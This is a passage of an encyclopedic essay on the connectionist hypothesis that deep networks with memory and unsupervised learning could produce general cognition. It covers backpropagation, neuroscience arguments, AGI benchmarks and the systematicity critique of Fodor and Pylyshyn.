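# Can Deep Learning with Memory and Unsupervised Learning Produce General Cognition? The Connectionist Case and Its Critics

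## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

Connectionism is the view that thinking arises from large numbers of simple connected units, and that what such a system can do depends mainly on the strengths of the connections, which it learns. In cognitive science it competes with the older idea that the mind works like a digital computer, manipulating symbols according to rules. It also underlies most present-day artificial intelligence. In its boldest form, connectionism implies that a large enough network will develop general cognition through training, so people can build a machine that thinks without finding out how thinking works. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether this is true and what a network might need besides size.

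### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of units that loosely resemble neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its output. Input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Output units give the answer, and "hidden" units make up the layers in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry observes that whatever a network accomplishes must depend primarily on its weights, because every unit does much the same calculation.

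Those weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure in a form that the field still uses. The method, called gradient descent, first measures the error, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is what an output unit produced, d is what it should have produced, and the sum runs over all output units and examples. It then calculates how the error would change if each weight w rose slightly (the derivative ∂E/∂w), and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step.

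An output unit should give 1 when a photograph shows a cat. For one such photograph, one hidden unit sends the output unit 0.8 over a connection of weight 0.5, and another sends it 0.5 over a connection of weight −0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which the S-shaped curve y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into an output of 0.574. The error is ½(0.574 − 1)², or about 0.091.

The derivative for each weight is the product of the miss (−0.426), the slope of the curve at that point (0.244) and the signal from that connection. The miss times the slope is −0.104, so the derivatives are −0.104 × 0.8 = −0.083 and −0.104 × 0.5 = −0.052. With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to 0.542 and −0.174. Given the same signals again, the unit outputs 0.586, with an error of 0.086. Training consists of a great many tiny improvements like this one.

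The hidden units need correcting too, but the training examples contain no right answers for them. Backpropagation therefore sends the −0.104 back over the same connections, multiplying it by each connection's weight. The first hidden unit receives −0.104 × 0.5 = −0.052, which means that a higher output from it would have reduced the error. The second receives −0.104 × −0.2 = +0.021, so a lower output would have helped. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights that feed those two units and repeats the process for each earlier layer.

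Hidden units can learn surprising representations that nobody programmed. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to recognise whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was its own mirror image. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, it could do this with two hidden units. In each unit, the weights on opposite sides of the midpoint were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. The weights within each half were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other row cancelled.

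In another experiment they used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, which gave 104 facts about who was whose aunt, son or husband. The network trained on 100 of them and got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Even so, one hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family.

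In this sense, no programmer writes a network's behaviour. People write the learning rule, choose the layers and collect the examples, but the features the network uses "are not designed by human engineers", as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) stressed in a review of deep learning (learning with many layers). It doesn't follow that brains learn this way. Rumelhart and colleagues said that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

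### From the perceptron to 2012

The idea of computing with idealised neurons was by then over forty years old. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces it to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proved in 1943 that networks of such neurons can compute any logical function. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron added weights that a machine could learn and classified patterns with some success.

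But the perceptron learned only in its final layer, which severely limited what it could learn. Suppose a unit should switch on when either of two inputs is on, but not when both are. Each input alone must push the unit over its threshold, so both together push it further over, and no choice of weights can prevent this. A hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on and suppresses the output solves the problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used this case in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* to show what hidden units are for, but Rosenblatt's procedure could not train them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, at a time when programs that manipulated symbols dominated research on the mind.

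Backpropagation removed the obstacle in 1986, the same year that *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that gave a movement its name, was published. Its contributors modelled psychological abilities as patterns of activity spread over many units working at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a famous model in which David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tenses of 460 English verbs. Partway through training, the network produced forms like "broked", as children do, and later corrected them. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the network handled some unfamiliar regular verbs badly, which they took as a sign that networks cannot master general rules.

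By the late 1990s, LeCun and colleagues recall, most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor solutions, which rarely happens with large networks. A group that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together revived some interest around 2006. The decisive result came in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes the winning network, which had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

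In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) credit the victory to efficient use of graphics processors and to more than a million labelled images, which Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected. The network had a few novelties but was basically of a kind that Yann LeCun's group had been developing for years. So an old method, with far more data and computing power than in the 1980s, had beaten the features that experts designed by hand. It was natural to wonder how far beyond vision the method would work.

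### Kinds of learning and kinds of memory

The 2012 network used supervised learning, which means that every training image came labeled with the right answer. A child learns this way when a parent points at the animals in a picture book and names them. In unsupervised learning there are no labels, and the learner must find structure in the data, as a baby does when it overhears talk and picks up which sounds tend to go together. The term here includes self-supervised learning, in which a network predicts one part of the data from another, such as a missing word from the words around it. Reinforcement learning works from the rewards and punishments that follow actions, as when someone finds out by trial and error which jokes make their friends laugh.

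These methods differ greatly in how much a model can learn from each example. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label chosen from N categories carries at most log₂ N bits of information, or about ten bits for ImageNet's thousand classes. A reward carries similarly little. The image itself contains far more, which is a large part of why connectionists expected so much from learning without labels.

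Psychologists also distinguish kinds of memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing artificial general intelligence, defines semantic memory as memory for facts and general information not tied to a particular occasion, and episodic memory as memory for specific events. You use semantic memory to know that buses run late on Sundays, and episodic memory to remember waiting in the rain for a bus last Sunday. Working memory holds and manipulates information for the current task, such as the intermediate results when you multiply 17 by 6 in your head.

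A trained network arguably has semantic memory, since its weights store regularities from many examples. Episodic memory is harder, as the worked update above shows. One exposure moved the output from 0.574 to 0.586, whereas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a child who sees a Segway once knows right away what it is. A bigger step would store the new item faster, but it would also disturb everything else the network has learned, because the same weights encode it all. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new.

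### What would count as general cognition

General cognition means the ability to learn, reason, plan and remember across unfamiliar tasks about as widely as a person can, but this definition is hard to turn into a measurement.

One difficulty is choosing which person to compare a system with. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose comparing a system's performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. A system could easily meet the first standard but not the second. Neither standard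 includes economic usefulness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also leaves it out, and uses as its standard the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, excluding physical skills.

How the scores are combined matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues split cognition into ten domains worth 10% each and scored two OpenAI models that are now out of date, giving GPT-4 (2023) a total of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a total of 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A plain average puts it more than halfway to general cognition. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), however, treats general intelligence as sufficiency in every domain, so strength in one cannot simply make up for weakness in another. One way to enforce this is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth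 root, which reduces GPT-5's total to zero.

Another question is what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, and judge it by what it accomplishes rather than how. They concede that a system that looks up a historical event on the internet has demonstrated search, not memory. The same problem applies to the claim that a network remembers things once a searchable store is attached to it. Critics who insist on human-like mechanisms set an even harder test.

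### Three claims of decreasing strength

The *extreme connectionist hypothesis* is the claim that general cognition will emerge from training large enough networks, without anyone understanding in detail how cognition works. The name is used here for convenience, and few people have held the view without qualification. According to *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure*, most connectionists were far from this extreme even in the 1980s, though they shared the idea that higher levels of organisation arise from lower ones.

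In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer designer Daniel Hillis (1988) imagined wiring up artificial neurons until the network reached a critical mass and spontaneously began to think. He wrote that the idea was seductive because it would allow people to construct intelligence "without first understanding it". But he objected that emergence does not explain how to build such a system or why it would work.

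Training answers part of this, since gradient descent finds the weights. It leaves open how to wire the network, what data to use and which error to reduce, and it gives little insight into why the trained network works. Size alone is not enough. Hillis guessed that an intelligent machine would need to store about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. At 32 bits per parameter, the 2012 network held nearly two billion bits, but it could only classify photographs. The comparison is loose, because Hillis assumed the most compact encoding possible and learned weights are surely not that compact.

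The extreme hypothesis says only that a network's designer can do without a detailed theory of thought. It allows for built-in structure, since every network has an architecture and a learning rule, but critics sometimes also attribute to it the claim that the mind starts out blank. The psychologist Gary Marcus describes cognition as a function of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience. He takes empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, to set the formats and the innate knowledge to zero and the algorithms close to zero. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) replies, it seems correctly, that practically no influential empiricist believed this, since a mind with no structure at all would learn nothing from any amount of experience.

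The *augmented hypothesis* (again just a label) is the more cautious claim that deep networks which succeed at perception will reach general cognition once they have episodic memory and unsupervised learning. Deng (2016) came close to this in the slides of a conference lecture, dividing general intelligence into perception and cognition, listing memory under cognition, and proposing to reach the whole by adding reinforcement and unsupervised learning to deep learning. LeCun and colleagues likewise expected unsupervised learning to become far more important, and they discussed new networks with memory modules. They did not promise general cognition, but wrote that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, which is more a research programme than a forecast. The augmented hypothesis also loses some of the extreme one's appeal, because somebody has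 to understand cognition well enough to know which parts are missing.

On the *modest view*, networks are one component among several, alongside others such as explicit rules or a symbolic memory. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, Papert, who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, called it a category error to suppose that a mechanism common to many systems explains them all. Falling in love and playing chess may both depend on networks of neurons, but we would still want to know what makes them different. The boundary between the modest view and the augmented hypothesis is blurry, since a network with enough extra parts becomes one component among several.

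All three claims leave open whether minds use symbols. Hillis expected symbolic thought to be an emergent property of a network, and a believer in the extreme hypothesis could agree.

One group of critics, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, argues that thought has a structure, so that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". In their view, networks lack this structure unless they merely implement a symbol system. The other group doubts that scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computation without changing the method, will be enough. In 2021 this group included Bengio and colleagues, three of deep learning's pioneers.

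## The case from perception and the brain

The optimists start from the fact that a mass of slow, connected cells in the human brain already thinks. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review mostly by DeepMind researchers, calls the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows, though nobody put it in exactly this form and the pieces are spread across the connectionists' writings.

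1. Human thought comes from networks of fairly simple neurons that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. This is an empirical claim, and Bengio and colleagues give it as the original motivation for research on neural networks.
2. A large enough artificial network can compute whatever a network of neurons computes. Part of this is mathematics, and part is an empirical claim about how much a single neuron does.
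3. Given enough examples, training will find weights that make the network do it. This is empirical. By the mid-2010s there was good evidence for it in vision and speech, and much less for anything that takes people longer thought.
4. The rest of cognition uses the same kind of learning as perception, apart from a few functions that researchers can identify, such as episodic memory and learning without labels. This is an empirical claim about brains, and the shakiest of the five.
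5. Engineers can add those functions to a network without first finding out how thinking works. This is a forecast, and the only way to check it is to try.

If all five hold, so does the augmented hypothesis. The extreme hypothesis allows for no missing functions, so it requires more than these five.

### What a person can do in a tenth of a second

Ilya Sutskever, who built the 2012 ImageNet network with Krizhevsky and Hinton and later co-founded OpenAI, argued that neural networks should be capable of perception. Guerzhoy and Sutskever (2016) call this argument the "Deep Learning Hypothesis" in *Overview*, a set of slides for a Toronto course. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people can solve simple perceptual tasks in 0.1 seconds, which leaves time for at most 100 × 0.1 = 10 firings in a row. Each layer of a network is one step of a parallel computation, so a big ten-layer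 network should be able to do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds. Sutskever was still making the argument in 2024, in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

The idea was old, as Sutskever told David Beyer in a 2015 interview. *The Architecture of Mind* contains an earlier version, which Rumelhart credits to Jerome Feldman, who called it the "100-step program" constraint. Perceiving something, retrieving a memory or understanding a sentence takes about a second, which gives the brain time for only about a hundred steps. Rumelhart used this to argue against the serial computer as a model of the mind. A program that runs a hundred instructions in sequence can do very little, so the brain must do a great deal at each step. Sutskever used this constraint on theories of the brain to make a prediction about machines.

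The step from ten firings to ten layers is sounder than it looks. The brain is full of feedback connections, and in a simple layered network signals only travel forward, but this matters less than one might think. Take any network of N units, feedback included, that updates all its units together ten times. Make a copy of it for each update and connect each copy to the next one. The result is a ten-layer network with N units in each layer that computes the same thing. The price is size, which is why Sutskever specified a *big* network. CBMM's *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a talk at MIT, puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 100 billion, roughly 150,000 times the number of units in the 2012 network. (Real neurons don't update in lockstep either, so the equivalence is only approximate.)

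The argument so far concerns what a network could do with the right weights. Sutskever told Beyer that whether a model can represent a good solution is "the primary question", and that if it can, what remains is to get the data and train it. The slides are more careful, noting that a Python program can express a great deal but that no learning algorithm can produce the program from its inputs and outputs. Logistic regression, which amounts to a network with no hidden layers, is easy to train but too weak to do much. Deep networks were supposed to be both powerful and trainable.

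Experiments provided the evidence that deep networks could be trained. In the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020), Sutskever recalled becoming convinced in 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. His main remaining doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. The ImageNet result then supported his view for one perceptual task with labelled data. According to the slides, "success is guaranteed" with a large enough network, labelled training set and budget, but unsupervised learning was still very hard.

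### Is a neuron a unit?

The argument counts one firing of a neuron as one operation by one artificial unit. Sutskever said on the podcast that he had assumed the two were not that different and decided to "roll with it". He had told Beyer the analogy was "faint".

Artificial units bear only a faint resemblance to biological neurons. In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2023) trained networks to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. Most of the complexity came from the neuron's branching dendrites and from NMDA receptors, which make its response to a combination of inputs very different from a simple sum. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a note from a brain research centre at the Hebrew University,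 imitating one neuron took about 600 to 900 artificial units. Human neurons seem to be even harder to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks with 128 units per layer predicted a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron of the same type at every depth tested.

If each of ten neural steps needs five to eight layers, the ten-layer network grows to 50 to 80 layers. The slogan's ten layers would then be too few, but this does little harm to the research programme. Sutskever counted 25 layers or more in the best vision networks of 2015, and much deeper ones soon followed. Some of the extra size may also come from using units poorly suited to imitating a neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) notes that the imitating network needed millions of parameters, and proposes a smaller model that uses slowly decaying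 memories and combines inputs in a highly nonlinear way.

Nobody knows how much of a neuron's capacity the brain uses. The 2012 network recognised objects fairly well with only eight layers of learned weights, so most of the biological complexity was unnecessary, at least for that task. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but it is based on an experiment, not on the timing of neurons.

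### From a tenth of a second to an hour

Most thinking takes longer than 0.1 seconds. At 100 steps a second, an hour's work on a geometry problem allows 360,000 sequential steps. Training a network with that many separate layers is impractical, so the system has to reuse its layers. It then needs memory for intermediate results, a way to choose what to look at next, and a training method that can identify which of many thousands of steps went wrong. It also needs to catch its own mistakes. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is right only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

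The timing argument covers none of this, and Sutskever didn't claim it did. He told Beyer that depth makes a network powerful because it is the sequential part of the computation, and that models able to run for more steps should be able to express more intricate algorithms. He had hopes for attention, in which a network compares a query with each part of the input and averages the parts, giving the most weight to those most like the query. A language model that writes out its reasoning also gains steps, since each new word requires another pass through the layers. In the 2024 talk, which CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning* transcribes in part, he likened what people do in a tenth of a second to intuition, or "gut feeling", and treated reasoning as a further ability that models were only beginning to show.

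### One learning machine or many modules

An optimist can try to close the gap by arguing that the brain itself uses one method for everything, as Jacob Cannell did in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. In his view, people learn nearly all their mental algorithms and are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits.

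The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the rival view that the mind is a collection of programs that natural selection specialised for particular problems, such as recognising faces, finding mates and watching for predators. If they are right, people who want to build a mind may have to rediscover what evolution put into it, whereas Cannell's view implies that a general learner with suitable data should be enough.

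Cannell argues partly from the size of the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. The human genome has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, so it holds at most one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. But this only rules out a blueprint that specifies every connection. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, enough for many specialised programs even if most of the genome serves other functions, and a short rule can generate elaborate wiring. Cannell admits that such considerations are hard to quantify.

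Experiments on rewired brains are stronger evidence. Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory thalamus, which feeds the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer review the results in detail in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). The auditory cortex developed patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and its internal connections came to resemble visual ones. In a follow-up study, the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the usual visual pathway did not significantly affect how well they detected lights, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex almost eliminated this ability.

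Cannell adds that blind people can learn a primitive kind of vision from a device that stimulates the tongue, and that some navigate by making clicks and listening for echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. He considers the combined evidence "decisive" against complex innate circuitry, at least in the cortex.

This evidence isn't decisive. One reader of the essay objected that specialised regions appear in much the same places across people and even species, that damage to one region can cause a specific deficit such as face blindness, and that many mammals behave in complex ways from birth. Cannell's replies were reasonable but incomplete. He said that damage to hardware also destroys the software running on it, and that small-brained, short-lived animals gain less from learning and so depend more on innate circuits. He could have added that a region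 might become visual in everyone because the fibres from the eyes always lead there.

More damagingly, Makin and Krakauer point out that auditory and visual cortex already share much of their basic architecture, so the ferret results may show only that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. The original investigators suggested this too. The ferrets also only had to detect a light, which doesn't require sensitivity to the angles of lines, and *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* reports that their vision was worse than normal. It is unknown what would have happened if the fibres had led to the prefrontal cortex, which is much less like a sensory area.

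The human evidence is similarly mixed. In blind people, touch and sound activate "visual" cortex mostly in higher regions, which may respond to several senses in sighted people too. In one study, magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' Braille errors, but such stimulation also affects areas beyond its target. Babies who have strokes around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities, which is hard to explain if any part of the cortex can learn anything. When language does recover after damage to the left hemisphere, it relies on the matching areas on the right, which are also active when healthy people use language.

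There is decent evidence that sight and hearing use much the same method, which fits the success of deep learning at both. Extending this argument to reasoning would require comparable evidence for the prefrontal cortex, and there is none. Even the brain Cannell describes is less uniform than his title suggests. It has a hippocampus that works like a database of experiences, basal ganglia that route information between regions, and a separate reward system. This description is much closer to the augmented hypothesis than to the extreme one.

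The biology also matters less than either side tends to assume. A network might learn from data what evolution had to build into the brain, and if the cortex is a universal learner, that might be because its learning rule is far better than gradient descent.

### The bitter lesson and the missing functions

The history of artificial intelligence offers an argument that doesn't depend on the brain. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning on a much larger scale.

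The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep networks, which rely even less on human knowledge, later outperformed those methods. In vision, researchers discarded the hand-designed features they had spent years on.

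Sutton's argument is impressive, but it generalizes from four cases. Two are board games, which have exact rules and a clear winner, so a machine can practise without limit. The other two are perception tasks. Someone settling a family quarrel or planning an expedition has neither unlimited practice nor a clear score. The lesson also isn't specific to networks, since learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. Sutton wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world. This supports the idea that nobody needs a theory of what minds contain, but somebody still has to find the right meta-methods, and there may be several.

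Hassabis and colleagues denied that the brain is a single uniform network that optimises one thing, and they picked out brain functions that AI researchers could borrow. Researchers had already taken ideas from neuroscience for the first four functions in the table. Hassabis and colleagues saw the most work left to do on the last four.

| Function | What it does for people | What networks had in 2017 |
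|---|---|---|
| Attention | Picks out the relevant part of a scene or a memory | Models that view an image in a series of glimpses |
| Episodic memory | Keeps a single experience | Game-playing networks that store and replay past experiences |
| Working memory | Holds information for the task in hand | Networks that read from and write to an external store |
| Continual learning | Adds new skills without loss of old ones | A method that slows changes to weights important for earlier tasks |
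| Intuitive physics | Makes sense of space, number and objects from infancy | Models that predict how simulated objects will move |
| Efficient learning | Grasps a new concept from a handful of examples | Progress at recognising a new handwritten character from one example |
| Transfer | Applies old knowledge in a new setting | Networks that use one video game to learn another faster |
| Imagination and planning | Tries out possible futures before acting | Forward search in Go, but no general way to learn a rich model of the world |

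Their account also explains why memory should have its own mechanism. According to a prominent theory of the brain, the hippocampus stores an event after a single exposure and then replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly. The replays are interleaved with other experience, so the cortex can learn the new event without catastrophic forgetting.

If Hassabis and colleagues were right, general cognition needs more than episodic memory and unsupervised learning. An optimist can reply that a network might learn some of the other functions during training, without any special machinery. A survey of the brain can't settle this, because engineers may not have to build in every function that people have.

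### Percepts and concepts

So far the optimists have treated thought as an extension of perception. A 2017 objection to this view starts from logic. People understand general statements such as "all men are mortal" and can apply them to someone new. A logic with only "and", "or" and "not" can't express that statement, only the separate claims that Socrates is mortal, that Plato is mortal, and so on. Expressing "all" requires predicate logic, which has quantifiers. Someone who has observed 999 mortal men has good reason to expect that the next will be mortal too, but predicting this from data is different from deducing it from a general truth.

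Probability theory neatly extends propositional logic, but it is much harder to extend to statements with quantifiers, because one first has to decide what there is to count. If the data are images of 64 × 64 pixels, for example, one has to decide which of all the possible images are men, and then how that set corresponds to the set of "men" in 128 × 128 images from a better camera. According to this objection, networks learn *percepts*, which are clusters of data points that resemble one another. A *concept* is a category that still applies when the data are described differently, and nobody knows how to express one in terms that a learning algorithm could use.

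Could a network develop concepts unaided? The objection gives three reasons for doubt:

- Neural networks are restricted probabilistic models. If one puts a probability distribution on each weight, ordinary training amounts to finding the most likely weights. So if researchers can't solve a problem with Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities explicitly, they can't solve it with neural networks either, except where speed and size make the difference.
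- Deep learning succeeded in vision because researchers already understood images. Natural images are mostly smooth, so patterns at several scales describe them efficiently, and that is more or less what a convolutional network exploits. Nobody understands concepts that well.
- Computing power is a poor substitute for understanding in other sciences. Bigger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data have not reliably led to more successful drugs, and general intelligence "by accident" from a huge network seems about as likely as a cure for cancer by accident from a huge database.

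The conclusion is moderate. Thinking machines are possible, but they will take at least one more conceptual breakthrough on the scale of backpropagation.

The distinction between percepts and concepts is useful, but the objection runs together having an ability and having a theory of it. People reason about "all men" without a consistent scheme for assigning probabilities to quantified statements, so the ability can't depend on the scheme. The boundary is also blurry. A system that recognises a man in a photograph, a cartoon and a written description has a category that survives quite large changes of description. Whether trained networks contain such categories is something to find out by looking inside them. And anyone who doubts that networks have concepts should say beforehand which tasks require them, or every success will turn out not to have needed concepts after all. (Networks now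 write formal proofs full of quantifiers.)

The inference from Bayesian networks to neural networks fails as it stands, because its premise is only that nobody knows how to do something with Bayesian networks. A proof that no Bayesian network can do it would also apply to neural networks, if they really are a special case. But a solution nobody has found for Bayesian networks in general may still exist in the special case and be much easier to find there, because gradient descent works well on layered networks, while exact calculation in a general Bayesian network can take impossibly long. Anyone who allows for differences in speed and size has already accepted most of this.

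We also learn little about what goes on inside a trained network from a probabilistic description of its training. An ordinary computer, built from memory and logic gates, can run a program that proves theorems in predicate logic, and McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons can serve as the gates. A program that proves theorems and then outputs a confidence estimate would be a kind of probabilistic model, but it would still be doing logic.

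The claim about vision is half right. Convolution does build in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and Sutskever acknowledged that it echoes what neuroscientists had learned about the visual cortex. But methods that built in far more knowledge of images lost to convolutional networks. According to Sutton, modern networks kept only convolution and certain invariances and learned the rest from data. Vision systems needed a small amount of very general knowledge from their designers. Something similar may be true of concepts, although nobody could have known in 2017 what that knowledge would be.

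The comparison with drug research is weaker. Drug trials are slow and costly, and chemists can rarely learn from a failure how to change the molecule, whereas backpropagation computes which way to adjust every weight after each batch of examples. The comparison still holds in one respect, because fast feedback helps only if the error being reduced is related to the goal, and there is no agreed error measure for general cognition.

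### What evolution shows

The standard reply to talk of accidents is that evolution produced minds without understanding anything, so a theory of thought can't be a precondition. This refutes the claim that it is impossible to build what one doesn't understand, but it does little to show how likely such an attempt is to succeed. Evolution worked on bodies, senses, brain layouts and learning rules for hundreds of millions of years and tested each variant in the real world, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of one design that a person has chosen. If training a network is like evolution, it may need a comparable search over designs; if it is like one lifetime's learning, somebody has to provide what evolution had already provided at birth. Evolution's one success is also weak evidence of how often such a process would work, because only creatures for whom it succeeded are around to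 cite it.

The same limit applies to the other arguments for optimism. The brain proves that some arrangement of slow, simple parts can think, and the timing of neurons makes it plausible that a network of manageable depth can do the quick parts of thinking. Showing that a particular design is sufficient would also require knowing that training it on obtainable data, at an affordable cost, produces the right weights, and reflecting on brains cannot reveal that. The sceptics' arguments from principle can show that there is no known reason for a method to work, but it may work anyway. Sutskever came to expect that new ideas would matter again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that the age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would begin in 2026.

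## The argument that thought needs structure, and what theorems show

The complaint that networks lack concepts has a sharper predecessor in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this kind of link systematicity and contrasted it with learning from a phrase book. Unlike a native speaker, a tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that it's raining, because each entry in the book is a separate item.

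1. Thought is systematic, and not only in people who can talk. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.
2. This is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, put together by a general rule, then anyone who can form it already has everything needed to form the reverse.
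4. Networks don't explain it. One node or pattern of activity may stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", but nothing about units and weights makes a network that has one of them have the other. An engineer could wire it either way.
5. A connectionist can add machinery that gives thoughts parts and makes the processing depend on how the parts fit together. But then the network has become a symbol system, and the units and weights merely describe what it is made of.

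In reasoning, too, a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer it from "P and Q", since the two premises are just two nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that no mind could have such gaps and that any theory allowing them must be badly wrong.

The systematicity argument is about why anyone who can think some thoughts can also think related ones. Most of the confusion about it comes from treating it as a prediction that networks will behave badly. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine that stored the four as a list would behave perfectly, and a list would probably be the most efficient way to build it. But if every creature that spoke the language had all four sentences, the list wouldn't explain why none had only three. Analyzing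 the sentences into two terms and a relation would explain it. Perfect test scores therefore can't settle the argument by themselves, and neither can a few mistakes.

This argument is a bigger problem for psychologists than for people who want to build a thinking machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, and so can run any symbol system. A network that worked this way would disappoint a psychologist who hoped to do without symbols, but it would still support the extreme connectionist hypothesis if training had produced the symbol system and nobody had to design it.

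What the argument does threaten is the expectation that ordinary training will do this dependably. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, draw the line in the right place: a single network with the right abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, whereas a training method that reliably produced such networks would. (They and Goodale and Mascarenhas both deny that anyone has one, on the basis of experiments that belong with the other tests of recombination.)

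The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his point is that the argument would apply to every network, including those that implement a symbol system. It would then follow that human thought is not systematic either, since the brain is a network. This objection works against a careless version of step 4 but is weaker against the full argument, because step 5 allows for networks that get their systematicity from the symbol system they implement.

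### Keeping track of who loves whom

The difficulty in answering step 4 is combining a network's separate patterns for John and Mary without losing track of who did what. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. For the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the features are John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally activates exactly the same six features.

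Giving each combination its own feature, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary, would remove the confusion, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

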